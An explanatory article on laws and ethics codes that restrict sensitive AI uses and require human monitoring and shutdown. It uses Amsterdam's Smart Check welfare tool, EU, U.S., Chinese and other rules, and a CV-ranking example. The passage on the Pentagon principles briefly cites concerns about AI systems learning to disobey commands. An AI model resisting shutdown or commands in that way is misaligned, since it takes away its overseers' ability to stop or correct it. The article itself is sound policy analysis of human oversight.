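# Rules that restrict AI in sensitive uses and require that people can shut it down

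## What these rules ask for

Legislatures, governments, standards bodies and professional associations issue rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these rules limit sensitive uses of AI, require that people can monitor a running system and switch it off when it departs from its intended behaviour, or do both. Sensitive uses are those that can strongly affect a person's rights, safety, health, livelihood or access to services. The usual examples are hiring, lending, policing, medical care and welfare.

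These texts define "AI" broadly. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official copy of the definitions in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition includes both a small scoring model in one city office and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

### A tool that flags welfare claims

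When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer a suspicious one to the city's investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced, and payments may stall in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

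In 2019 Amsterdam began to design a tool, Smart Check, to take over caseworkers' first review of welfare applications. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Applications scoring above 0.56 received further scrutiny, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check could not refuse anyone money. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in a Dutch government database, one employee checks the flag, a second investigates and a third decides the outcome.

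In its first tests, Smart Check wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The team changed how much weight each group's records carried in the training data, and the gap closed. In the summer of 2023, the city tried the tool on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time, Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The tool also sent more people to investigators, although it was meant to send fewer. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot, and caseworkers took over the screening again.

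Other governments are still testing such tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model that selects which claims to review for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department says staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, it said in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, since a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need not lead to a fraud inquiry. But the wording of a rule matters here, because one that covers only AI that makes decisions would miss a tool that selects claims for officials to review.

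### Why the two demands appear together

Several groups wanted to restrict Smart Check or similar tools. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to drop the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amnesty International wants public bodies to keep AI out of such decisions. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch NGO, would accept profiling welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions, provided the system ignores protected characteristics such as gender.

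The EU AI Act also bans some fraud detection tools but not others. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a banned system that a welfare agency uses to estimate fraud from unrelated data such as skin colour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover fraud detection for a clearly defined and lawful purpose.

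All of these positions depend on what people can know before the tool goes live. Monitoring and shutdown deal with the problems they failed to foresee. Amsterdam failed to foresee a good deal, even though the city had consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, carried out a human rights assessment, tested for bias and corrected the bias it found. A bias in the opposite direction appeared only in live use. Lighthouse Reports can explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of actual beneficiaries, so the cut-off score was probably too low for the real population. It is harder to explain why the bias changed direction. Nobody knew about that fault in 2022, so a rule written then could not have named it.

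A city that relied on close monitoring instead of restrictions would face two problems. First, monitoring finds harm only after it has started. Flags in the earlier tests had no consequences for applicants, but in the pilot, flagged applicants could be investigated. Second, some objections have nothing to do with malfunction. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do next. That objection would apply even if Smart Check were perfectly accurate, and monitoring would not detect it.

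Switching off an AI system has drawbacks too, because the choice is usually between two flawed ways of doing the job. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers working without the tool were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the tool, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center story that stopping it was "a decision to go back to the analog process", including its bias.

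### Who is responsible, and for what

Most of these rules divide duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider builds an AI system, or has it built, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. Amsterdam was both, since its staff developed Smart Check and its welfare department used it. The roles are often harder to assign. In Denmark, the company NNIT develops fraud-control algorithms to the specifications of ATP, a welfare agency, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). ATP seems to be the deployer, but under the EU definition it would also be a provider if it puts the algorithms into service under its own name.

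Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, correct, override or stop a system in use. The three employees behind each Smart Check score were one such arrangement. The city also taught its staff how to use the scores and wrote instructions against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Deviation is behaviour or performance outside what the system was designed, tested or authorised to do. It includes breakdowns, but also a tool that runs smoothly and produces the wrong pattern of results, as Smart Check did. Detecting that second kind requires a measure, and the choice of measure can determine which fault is found. In tests of the original model, Smart Check wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. But in the same data, *among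 the people it flagged*, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, on the grounds that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

A stop control lets a person halt one AI system while it is in use. For Smart Check, a setting that sent every new application straight to a caseworker would have been enough. Live scoring ran from June to August 2023, and Groot Wassink did not announce his decision to end the project until late November, when there was no live scoring left to halt. Such a delay may be tolerable for a trial with a planned end, but it would not be for a system that harms people every hour it runs.

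### Halting one system and halting a whole model

Smart Check ran for one department in one city. Many newer systems depend on a large general-purpose model that one company trains and many organisations use over the internet. Shutting down such a model is different, and describing it requires some additional terms.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. Running a model is called inference. A chatbot performs inference each time it writes a reply, and Smart Check did so each time it scored an application. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Because "most capable" is a poor legal test, lawmakers tend to use something measurable, usually the computing power or money that went into training. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives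 bill, would apply to systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), another House bill from the same month, uses "frontier model" and "frontier developer" as legal terms.

A shutdown capability is a developer's technical ability to stop a model everywhere the developer controls it. For a chatbot company, this would mean halting inference on its own servers and cutting off its users. A shutdown order is a government's binding instruction to slow, suspend or stop a model. Either can exist without the other, since a company may be able to stop its model in minutes in a country where no official can order it to, and an official may have the power to order a shutdown from a company that never built the means to comply.

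Suppose a benefits office answers claimants' questions with a chatbot built on a frontier model, and the chatbot starts giving wrong advice about eligibility. The office can take the chatbot off its website, which is a stop control. Claimants then have to telephone instead, but the underlying model keeps serving everyone else. If the developer halts the model itself, every hospital, bank and software firm that relies on it loses service at the same moment as the benefits office, even if they had seen nothing go wrong.

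The kill-switch bill had to address issues that hardly arise when a city turns off a scoring tool, such as how to notify users, whether to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. TechTarget, a technology publisher, advises chief information officers to consider such interventions in their contracts with AI vendors even before a law requires it.

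A model-wide shutdown reaches only the copies that the developer controls. If the weights are on other people's computers, the developer can stop its own service, but the model will keep running there.

People use "kill switch" both for turning off a tool in one office and for withdrawing a model from everyone, and they often apply arguments about one to the other. A clerk's ability to switch off a scoring tool without much trouble is weak evidence that a company could safely withdraw a model that millions use. The disruption from shutting down a whole model is also no reason to leave a benefits office without its own off switch.

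### What legal force the texts have

The same requirement, such as letting a human stop the system, can appear both in binding rules with heavy fines and in voluntary guidelines.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and courts and regulators can enforce it. The EU AI Act, which passed after Amsterdam had ended its pilot, belongs in this category because it is an EU regulation and applies directly in the member states. A particular duty can begin years after a statute passes. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. According to *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Act's conditions for AI that helps decide who gets public benefits were postponed and will apply only from 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in use by that date.

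The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is a bill, or proposed statute, and binds nobody. Its sponsors introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, it lapses and someone has to introduce it again.

An executive order is an instruction from a president to the executive branch. It can bind federal agencies immediately, without a vote in Congress, but it can impose duties on private companies only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The next president can revoke it.

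A technical standard gives detailed instructions for doing something, such as testing a stop control. Following one is normally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Some standards, called harmonised standards, have an intermediate status under EU law because a provider that follows one is presumed to have met the legal requirements it covers. Official guidelines have less legal force. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's bans give many worked examples but are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

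An ethics code states principles for people to follow. A professional body may discipline members who break its code, but courts will not enforce the code as law. Governments also issue texts without legal force. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy states, published principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 that include explainable systems, public consultation and audits. The Biden administration released a blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights" that gave nobody a right they could enforce in court, and the Trump administration rescinded it.

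## What ethics codes have said about limits and off switches

Parliaments, ministries, expert panels and international bodies issued ethics codes for AI between 2017 and 2022, while most legislatures were still debating whether to regulate it. Nearly all the codes contain a promise that people will stay in control. In some this means that a person can switch a system off, and in others only that a person can overrule one of its decisions.

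### Switching a system off at any time

In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law on robots. The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, by the Parliament's count. An annex contains a voluntary code for robotics engineers and two model "licences", one for designers and one for users. Under the designers' licence, designers "should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as long as these are consistent with "reasonable design objectives". The licence gives no further detail. The designer judges what is reasonable, and no particular fault or danger has to occur before someone uses the switch.

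The Parliament was thinking mainly of physical machines. Its proposed definition of a smart robot includes "at least a minor physical support", so Amsterdam's Smart Check, which was only software, would fall outside it. The Parliament also wanted the possibility of human control built into algorithmic decision-making generally, but its resolution put the kill switch only in the licence for robot designers.

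The annex also covers reversibility, which lets users undo a robot's last action or series of actions. Few discussions of off switches mention reversibility, though a switch prevents only future mistakes. Turning off Smart Check would have prevented wrong flags on later applicants, but someone would still have had to withdraw those already sent to investigators.

China's version is broader. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives humans "the right to terminate AI system operations at any time", without having to show that anything has gone wrong. That wording comes from a Georgetown University translation. Another English version, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, uses "suspend" instead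 of "terminate". The difference would matter a good deal in a law, because a suspended system can be expected to resume.

### Switching a system off after a fault

The U.S. military's AI principles call for the ability to shut off systems that behave in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee of technology executives and scholars, spent 15 months consulting experts and the public for its 2019 draft, *AI Principles*. The draft's fifth principle, "Governable", would have the Pentagon design AI systems to allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" when a deployed system shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior". In February 2020, the Department of Defense published the final version in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, committing itself to "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended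 behavior".

The department dropped the words "human or automated", so the final text allows for an automatic cut-off but does not require one. In a supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board had warned that people cannot supervise every system all the time, and that opposing AI systems might set each other off, as trading programs do in a stock-market "flash crash". In such a case, an automatic cut-off may be the only kind fast enough.

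The board also explained in a footnote why it had not gone further, after considering whether people should be able to disable an AI system completely. The military may already use systems without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and the board thought that a stricter standard for AI "could constrain the Department". It granted that worries about AI systems learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable". The resulting promise covers systems that misbehave, but its loose wording does not require the Pentagon to be able to recall every system at every moment.

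A trigger of this kind works only if someone has written down what the system is supposed to do. The Pentagon's fourth principle, "Reliable", partly covers this by requiring explicit, well-defined uses. Amsterdam could judge its Smart Check pilot a failure because it had stated its aims for the system beforehand.

OECD members took a similar line in May 2024 when they revised the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the revision expanded the safety principle to call for mechanisms by which systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned" when there is a risk of undue harm or undesired behaviour. Including repair is sensible, since many faults should be corrected and the system retested before anyone considers a shutdown. According to *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's account of the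 update, 47 jurisdictions now endorse the principles.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, leave each organisation to decide when a way to stop the AI is needed. They include an assessment list of questions for organisations that build or use AI. One question is whether the organisation has ensured a "stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation where needed". The next is whether this procedure aborts the process entirely, aborts part of it or hands control to a person. For a benefits office, handing control to a person would usually be best, because applications keep arriving after the software stops. An organisation can answer "no" to the stop-button question without breaking any rule.

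### Overruling a decision while the system keeps running

Russia's *AI Ethics Code* (2021), which covers only civilian systems, calls for people to be able to cancel or prevent "socially and legally significant decisions" by AI wherever this is "reasonably applicable". It also encourages organisations to let users end a conversation with an AI system in sensitive areas. Neither measure stops the system for anyone else. If a caseworker in Amsterdam had rejected one mistaken flag, Smart Check would have scored the next application the same way. Correcting errors case by case can also hide a pattern unless someone counts the corrections.

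The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, reserves the final decision for a person when the effects would be irreversible or hard to reverse, or when lives are at stake. A year later, Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship drew on it in *The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, which opposes forcing people to submit to AI decisions without a right of human intervention. The ministry also wants developers to build automated monitoring that raises an alert when a system's efficiency or output is defective. The code does not mention what should happen after the alert. The closest it comes to providing an exit is a right to leave the metaverse, a shared virtual world, "at any time and any place".

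### Limits on use, and who answers for the harm

The codes restrict fewer uses than their language suggests. UNESCO's is the firmest, since it rejects using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Jordan's ministry opposes manipulating people's thinking, tracking them in ways that violate their privacy, and using AI output for blackmail. The Russian code prohibits systems capable of purposefully harming people, property or the environment, and would place "general" AI under state control. China's norms forbid illegal uses and those that endanger national security or public safety, which adds little to existing law. The Pentagon's principles don't rule out any particular use, although a separate directive already covered autonomous weapons.

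Most of these limits concern bad purposes, so they would rarely restrict a well-meant tool in a sensitive area such as welfare or hiring. Under the Russian code, for example, developers should check that their data and algorithms do not lead to *intentional* discrimination. Smart Check's developers never intended to flag women more often, so such a check would have found nothing wrong.

The codes agree that a human must answer for harm, but they differ on who that can be. Jordan's ministry wants "natural persons" to be accountable, never the technical system itself. The Russian code accepts either an individual or a legal entity, such as a company. The European Parliament's code for engineers treats humans, not robots, as the responsible agents, but the resolution containing it also invited the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have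 to make good any damage they cause.

The board's draft for the Pentagon said that human beings should remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The Pentagon dropped only "outcomes" from that list when it adopted the text, and gave no reason in its announcement. An officer who follows every procedure for developing and using a system might accept responsibility for those steps but deny responsibility for what the system then does.

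| Code | Uses it would limit | Who is accountable | Can a person stop the system? | What triggers a stop | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2017 | Turning robots into weapons; using personal data without consent | Humans, with "electronic persons" as a later option | Yes, with a kill switch | Not stated | None; voluntary |
| EU expert group, 2019 | No bans; more care where stakes are higher | Organisations that build or use AI | Yes, "where needed" | Left to the organisation | None; voluntary |
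| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Uses outside a defined domain | Human beings, including for outcomes | Yes, or an automatic cut-off | Unintended escalatory or other behaviour | None; advice only |
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | Uses outside those defined | Department personnel | Yes, by unspecified means | Unintended behaviour | Internal; Joint AI Center coordinates |
| OECD, revised 2024 | No bans | Those who build or run AI, according to their role | Yes; also override or repair | Risk of undue harm; undesired behaviour | None; not binding |
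| UNESCO, 2021 | Social scoring; mass surveillance | People or existing legal entities | Final human say on some decisions | Irreversible or life-and-death effects | No sanctions; urges states to legislate |
| China, 2021 | Illegal uses; threats to security or public safety | Humans | Yes | None needed | None specified |
| Russia, 2021 | Purposeful harm | An individual or legal entity | Can cancel a decision or end a conversation | Not stated | Voluntary; public register and ethics officers |
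| Jordan, 2022 | Manipulation, intrusive tracking, blackmail | Natural persons | Human intervention, but no off switch | An alert for defects, but no stop | Complaints to the ministry; awards |

### What the codes leave out

Hardly any of the codes specify who may shut a system down. China's norms give the right to "humans", which could mean the operator, a regulator or any user. If any user has the right, a single welfare applicant with a complaint could shut down a scoring system for a whole city. If only the operator has it, the right adds little to what a computer's owner can already do. For robotics research, the European Parliament's annex gives the role to a research ethics committee, which should consider withdrawing approval from a study that is being run unethically. If it does, the research should stop. The annex doesn't give anyone this role once the robot is on sale.

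Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, argues that law cannot control machines directly and has to work through rules for the people who make and use them. On that view, a statement that AI must remain under human control has little practical effect until particular people have a duty to watch the system or stop it, because otherwise no one has failed in a duty when it keeps running. Gervais considers kill switches necessary "but far from sufficient", and would also require people to program ethical norms into the machines.

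The codes say even less about how quickly a system must stop. China's norms let a person stop a system "at any time" but do not limit how long the system may take to stop. Jordan's ministry wants developers and operators to handle complaints without delay, but a complaint comes after the harm. The U.S. board knew about the problem and quoted Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, on decisions that may take "seconds and microseconds". Neither the board nor the department then set a time limit. The codes could have required each operator to set its own limit, since a single limit for everything from payroll software to missile defence would make no sense.

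The codes also include little protection for people who depend on a system when it stops. China's codes do the most, with provisions for emergency mechanisms, plans to compensate losses and, where necessary, alternatives for vulnerable groups. The U.S. board recommended "graceful failure" for complex systems, so that one part can fail without bringing down the rest. None of the codes addresses the problem Amsterdam faced, where the fallback was caseworkers with biases of their own.

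### Two phrases that reached binding rules

The expert group's "stop button" reappears in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. People overseeing a high-risk use, meaning a sensitive use that the Act permits only under conditions, must be able to halt the system in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure." The Act drops the expert group's question about handing control to a person and adds the requirement of a safe state. Its preamble names the 2019 guidelines, so the similar wording is more than a coincidence. Lawmakers may also have had in mind the emergency stop buttons on factory machines, which long predate AI codes.

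The Pentagon's wording spread faster. In December 2020, ten months after the department adopted its principles, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on the use of AI by federal agencies, mostly outside defence. The order cites those principles and calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" applications whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. This is a better trigger than "unintended behavior" because it clearly covers a system that works as built but produces the wrong results. However, the order places no duty on private companies.

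### Whether codes without sanctions matter

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, criticised the Pentagon's principles in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project," she said, pointing out that the word "appropriate", as in "appropriate levels of judgment", is open to many interpretations. Ethics-washing means using ethical language to look responsible without changing what one does. Shanahan told reporters that the principles were helping to regain the technology industry's support after protests by Google employees led the company to leave a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse aerial images. That doesn't prove Suchman right, but it shows that the principles were useful for public relations.

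The other codes are open to the same suspicion. According to Georgetown's introduction to its translation of the Chinese norms, they contain no means of enforcement and no punishments. Organisations join the Russian code voluntarily, and their membership may be taken into account when they seek support. The code's English text leaves blank the name of the body that runs its ethics commission. Jordan's ministry encourages companies to advertise their adoption of its code as a "marketing feature". A company could get these benefits without changing its systems.

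In defence of the codes, Shanahan told PBS that the principles are broad on purpose, so that soldiers are not bound by specific restrictions that could become outdated. This is a fair reason for general wording, but it does not explain why nobody outside the department can check compliance. Jordan's ministry makes the bolder claim that an ethical framework can influence people more than laws do because it guides their conscience without coercion, but it offers no evidence.

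The Pentagon's principles are also a special case, because the department can give orders to its own staff. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* expected the department to carry out many of the board's recommendations even though they were not binding. *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, was more guarded. It welcomed the draft as a milestone but warned that putting it into practice would be the hard part, requiring strong leadership, support from senior officers and more technical expertise.

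The most persuasive defence of ethics codes is that they supply language for later rules, as they did with the stop button and the power to deactivate. Lawmakers have less to negotiate when they borrow wording that governments and companies have already accepted. China has also moved from norms towards regulation. In April 2026 it issued a final trial version of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The draft required companies and universities to put their AI through ethics review.

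Even with this defence, much of the objection still holds, because the words became binding only when someone with legal authority adopted them. That can also take years. The EU's expert group published its stop-button question in April 2019, but the matching duty for AI that helps decide who gets public benefits does not begin until December 2027. For those eight and a half years, a welfare office could run such a system without a stop button and not break either the guidelines or Article 14.

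## How laws decide which uses are sensitive

Unlike an ethics code, a statute with fines requires a company to know whether its product counts as a sensitive use, so legislators need a test that a lawyer can apply to a particular tool. They have tried three tests. The first is whether the AI is used in a listed area of life, as in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The second is how strongly a decision affects a person, as in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The third is how much the AI contributed to the decision, as in a Colorado statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most laws combine these tests to some degree.

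### The EU's list of areas

Under the AI Act, a provider first has to work out whether its system is high-risk. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify.

One route covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product. It applies only if an EU law listed in Annex I requires an outside body to assess the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. AI that only adds convenience, assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

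The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed in each area are high-risk. Under essential services, for example, the annex lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance.

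The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions and sales material. The company behind a general chatbot does not become the provider of a high-risk system merely because an employer uses the chatbot to sort applicants. The employer has changed the system's intended purpose, so it can become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot company must then share documentation and technical access, but the Omnibus exempts it from this if it clearly stated that customers should not turn its product into a high-risk system.

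A listed use can still qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, for instance to check whether a teacher's grades have drifted, and does not replace or influence the teacher's assessment without proper human review.
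- It prepares material for a later assessment, for example by translating or indexing files.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption does not apply to it. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Almost any tool that scores named individuals does this. Amsterdam's Smart Check did, so it could not have qualified for the exemption, even though employees made the final decision.

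Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasoning before they sell the system, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by BEUC, an association of European consumer groups, urged lawmakers to keep the registration requirement. Lawmakers kept it but cut items from the form, including the provider's summary of why its system is not high-risk. Outsiders can still see which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but not its reasoning.

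### The effect on the person

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions according to their effects rather than a list of areas. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

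The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving SCHUFA's score for her, and SCHUFA refused to tell her how it had weighed her data. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

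The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, people in her position would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and the agency, which could, denied having decided anything.

The ruling makes a test that was meant to be about effects on people also depend on how much the machine contributed. It leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the reliance is "strong". In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to set out when fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right against them. That proposal is in a separate package from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not amend the GDPR.

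### The AI's part in the decision

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States in May 2024 and has never enforced it. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

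Colorado's new statute drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), though existing discrimination law still applies. "It was pretty aggressive," said Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both statutes, in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new statute covers decisions from 1 January 2027. xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

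To find out whether the new law covers a tool, a company has to check three things:

- The technology must process personal data to produce an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone decide about an individual.
- The decision must be a "consequential decision", meaning broadly that it affects access, eligibility, selection or pay in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.
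- The output must "materially influence" that decision. It has to be more than a trivial factor, and it has to affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses do not count, and neither do tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to read.

A company that meets all three must tell people that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

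Nobody yet knows how much influence is "material". The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published with draft rules in August, asks for public comment on the phrase. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says the office also wants advice on how to divide responsibility between companies and the vendors whose tools they use. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the department's work in the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, and that amount won't pay for many investigations of how employers use their software.

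The law also does not fully cover all seven domains. It exempts most health-care organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. It also excludes fraud-prevention technology, so a tool like Smart Check would probably fall outside it, even though public benefits are one of the domains.

### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines an AI system as "high-impact" only if it operates in a listed area and may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loan screening, public services and the assessment of school pupils. A harmless scheduling tool in a hospital needs no exemption, because it doesn't meet the second condition. Companies assess their own systems first and can ask the science ministry to confirm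 the result. The government can add areas by decree. It has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 lists high-risk uses and would let regulators add others after weighing criteria such as the probability and severity of harm. It excludes AI that serves only as an intermediate step and does not influence the result. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, but it still needs the Chamber of Deputies' approval and the president's signature to become law.

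### One CV-ranking tool under each law

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. The employer uses a vendor's tool that scores each CV on how well the applicant is likely to perform, then ranks the CVs by score. A recruiter reads the top 40 and invites eight people to interview, and nobody reads the other 360.

Under the AI Act, the tool is high-risk. Annex III includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications" and to evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The exemption for preparatory work doesn't apply, however the recruiter uses the ranked list, because the tool predicts candidates' performance at work, which is profiling.

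Under Article 22 of the GDPR, two applicants for the same job can have claims of different strength, depending on whether a person read their CVs. The 360 whose CVs nobody read have a strong case that software alone rejected them, while the case is weaker for the 40 whose CVs the recruiter read. But if the recruiter just invited the eight highest scorers, the other 32 could cite the SCHUFA ruling and might hold the vendor responsible for the decision. That would extend a ruling on credit scores to hiring, where the gap in legal protection that worried the court also exists, because employers often can't explain a vendor's score.

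Colorado's law would cover all 400 applications, because the ranking determined which ones the recruiter read. An employer whose recruiter read every CV and gave the score hardly any weight could use the same tool without being covered. This gives employers a reason to say that their staff mostly ignore the scores, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove otherwise.

South Korea's law lists hiring as a covered area, so an AI hiring tool is high-impact if it may significantly affect applicants' rights, which seems likely. Brazil's bill lists screening job candidates as high-risk.

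Changing what the tool does shows more of the differences:

| What the tool does | EU AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 | Colorado, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks CVs, and nobody reads the lowest | High-risk | Probably applies to the unread applicants | Covered |
| Ranks CVs, but a recruiter reads them all and gives the rank little weight | High-risk | Does not apply | Probably not covered |
| Puts CVs into a standard layout | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it | Does not apply | Not covered |
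| Chooses who sees a job advertisement | High-risk | Seldom applies | Not covered, because the law excludes advertising |
| Ranks freelancers for a contract | Probably high-risk | Applies if nobody reviews the result | Not covered unless the work could lead to employment |

The answers differ mainly because the tests apply at different times. A vendor can classify its product under the AI Act before the first sale, because classification depends on the product's purpose. Colorado's test requires facts about how a particular employer uses the tool, and Article 22 requires facts about a decision on one person. The later tests are fairer to a company whose staff actually use their own judgment, but they make it harder for outsiders to know whether the law applies.

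### The EU's postponement

The vendor of the CV tool has no Annex III duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which the EU published on 24 July, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act's bans stayed in force, and the Omnibus added another that applies from December 2026.

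A high-risk system already on the market has to comply only if its design changes significantly after the start date, and the Omnibus applies this rule to a product model as a whole rather than to each copy. If the vendor lawfully sells a single copy of its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged product after that without meeting the new requirements. The August 2030 deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities, so existing systems for private employers have no final deadline. The effect of this exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change, because vendors often update their software and may retrain the model behind it.

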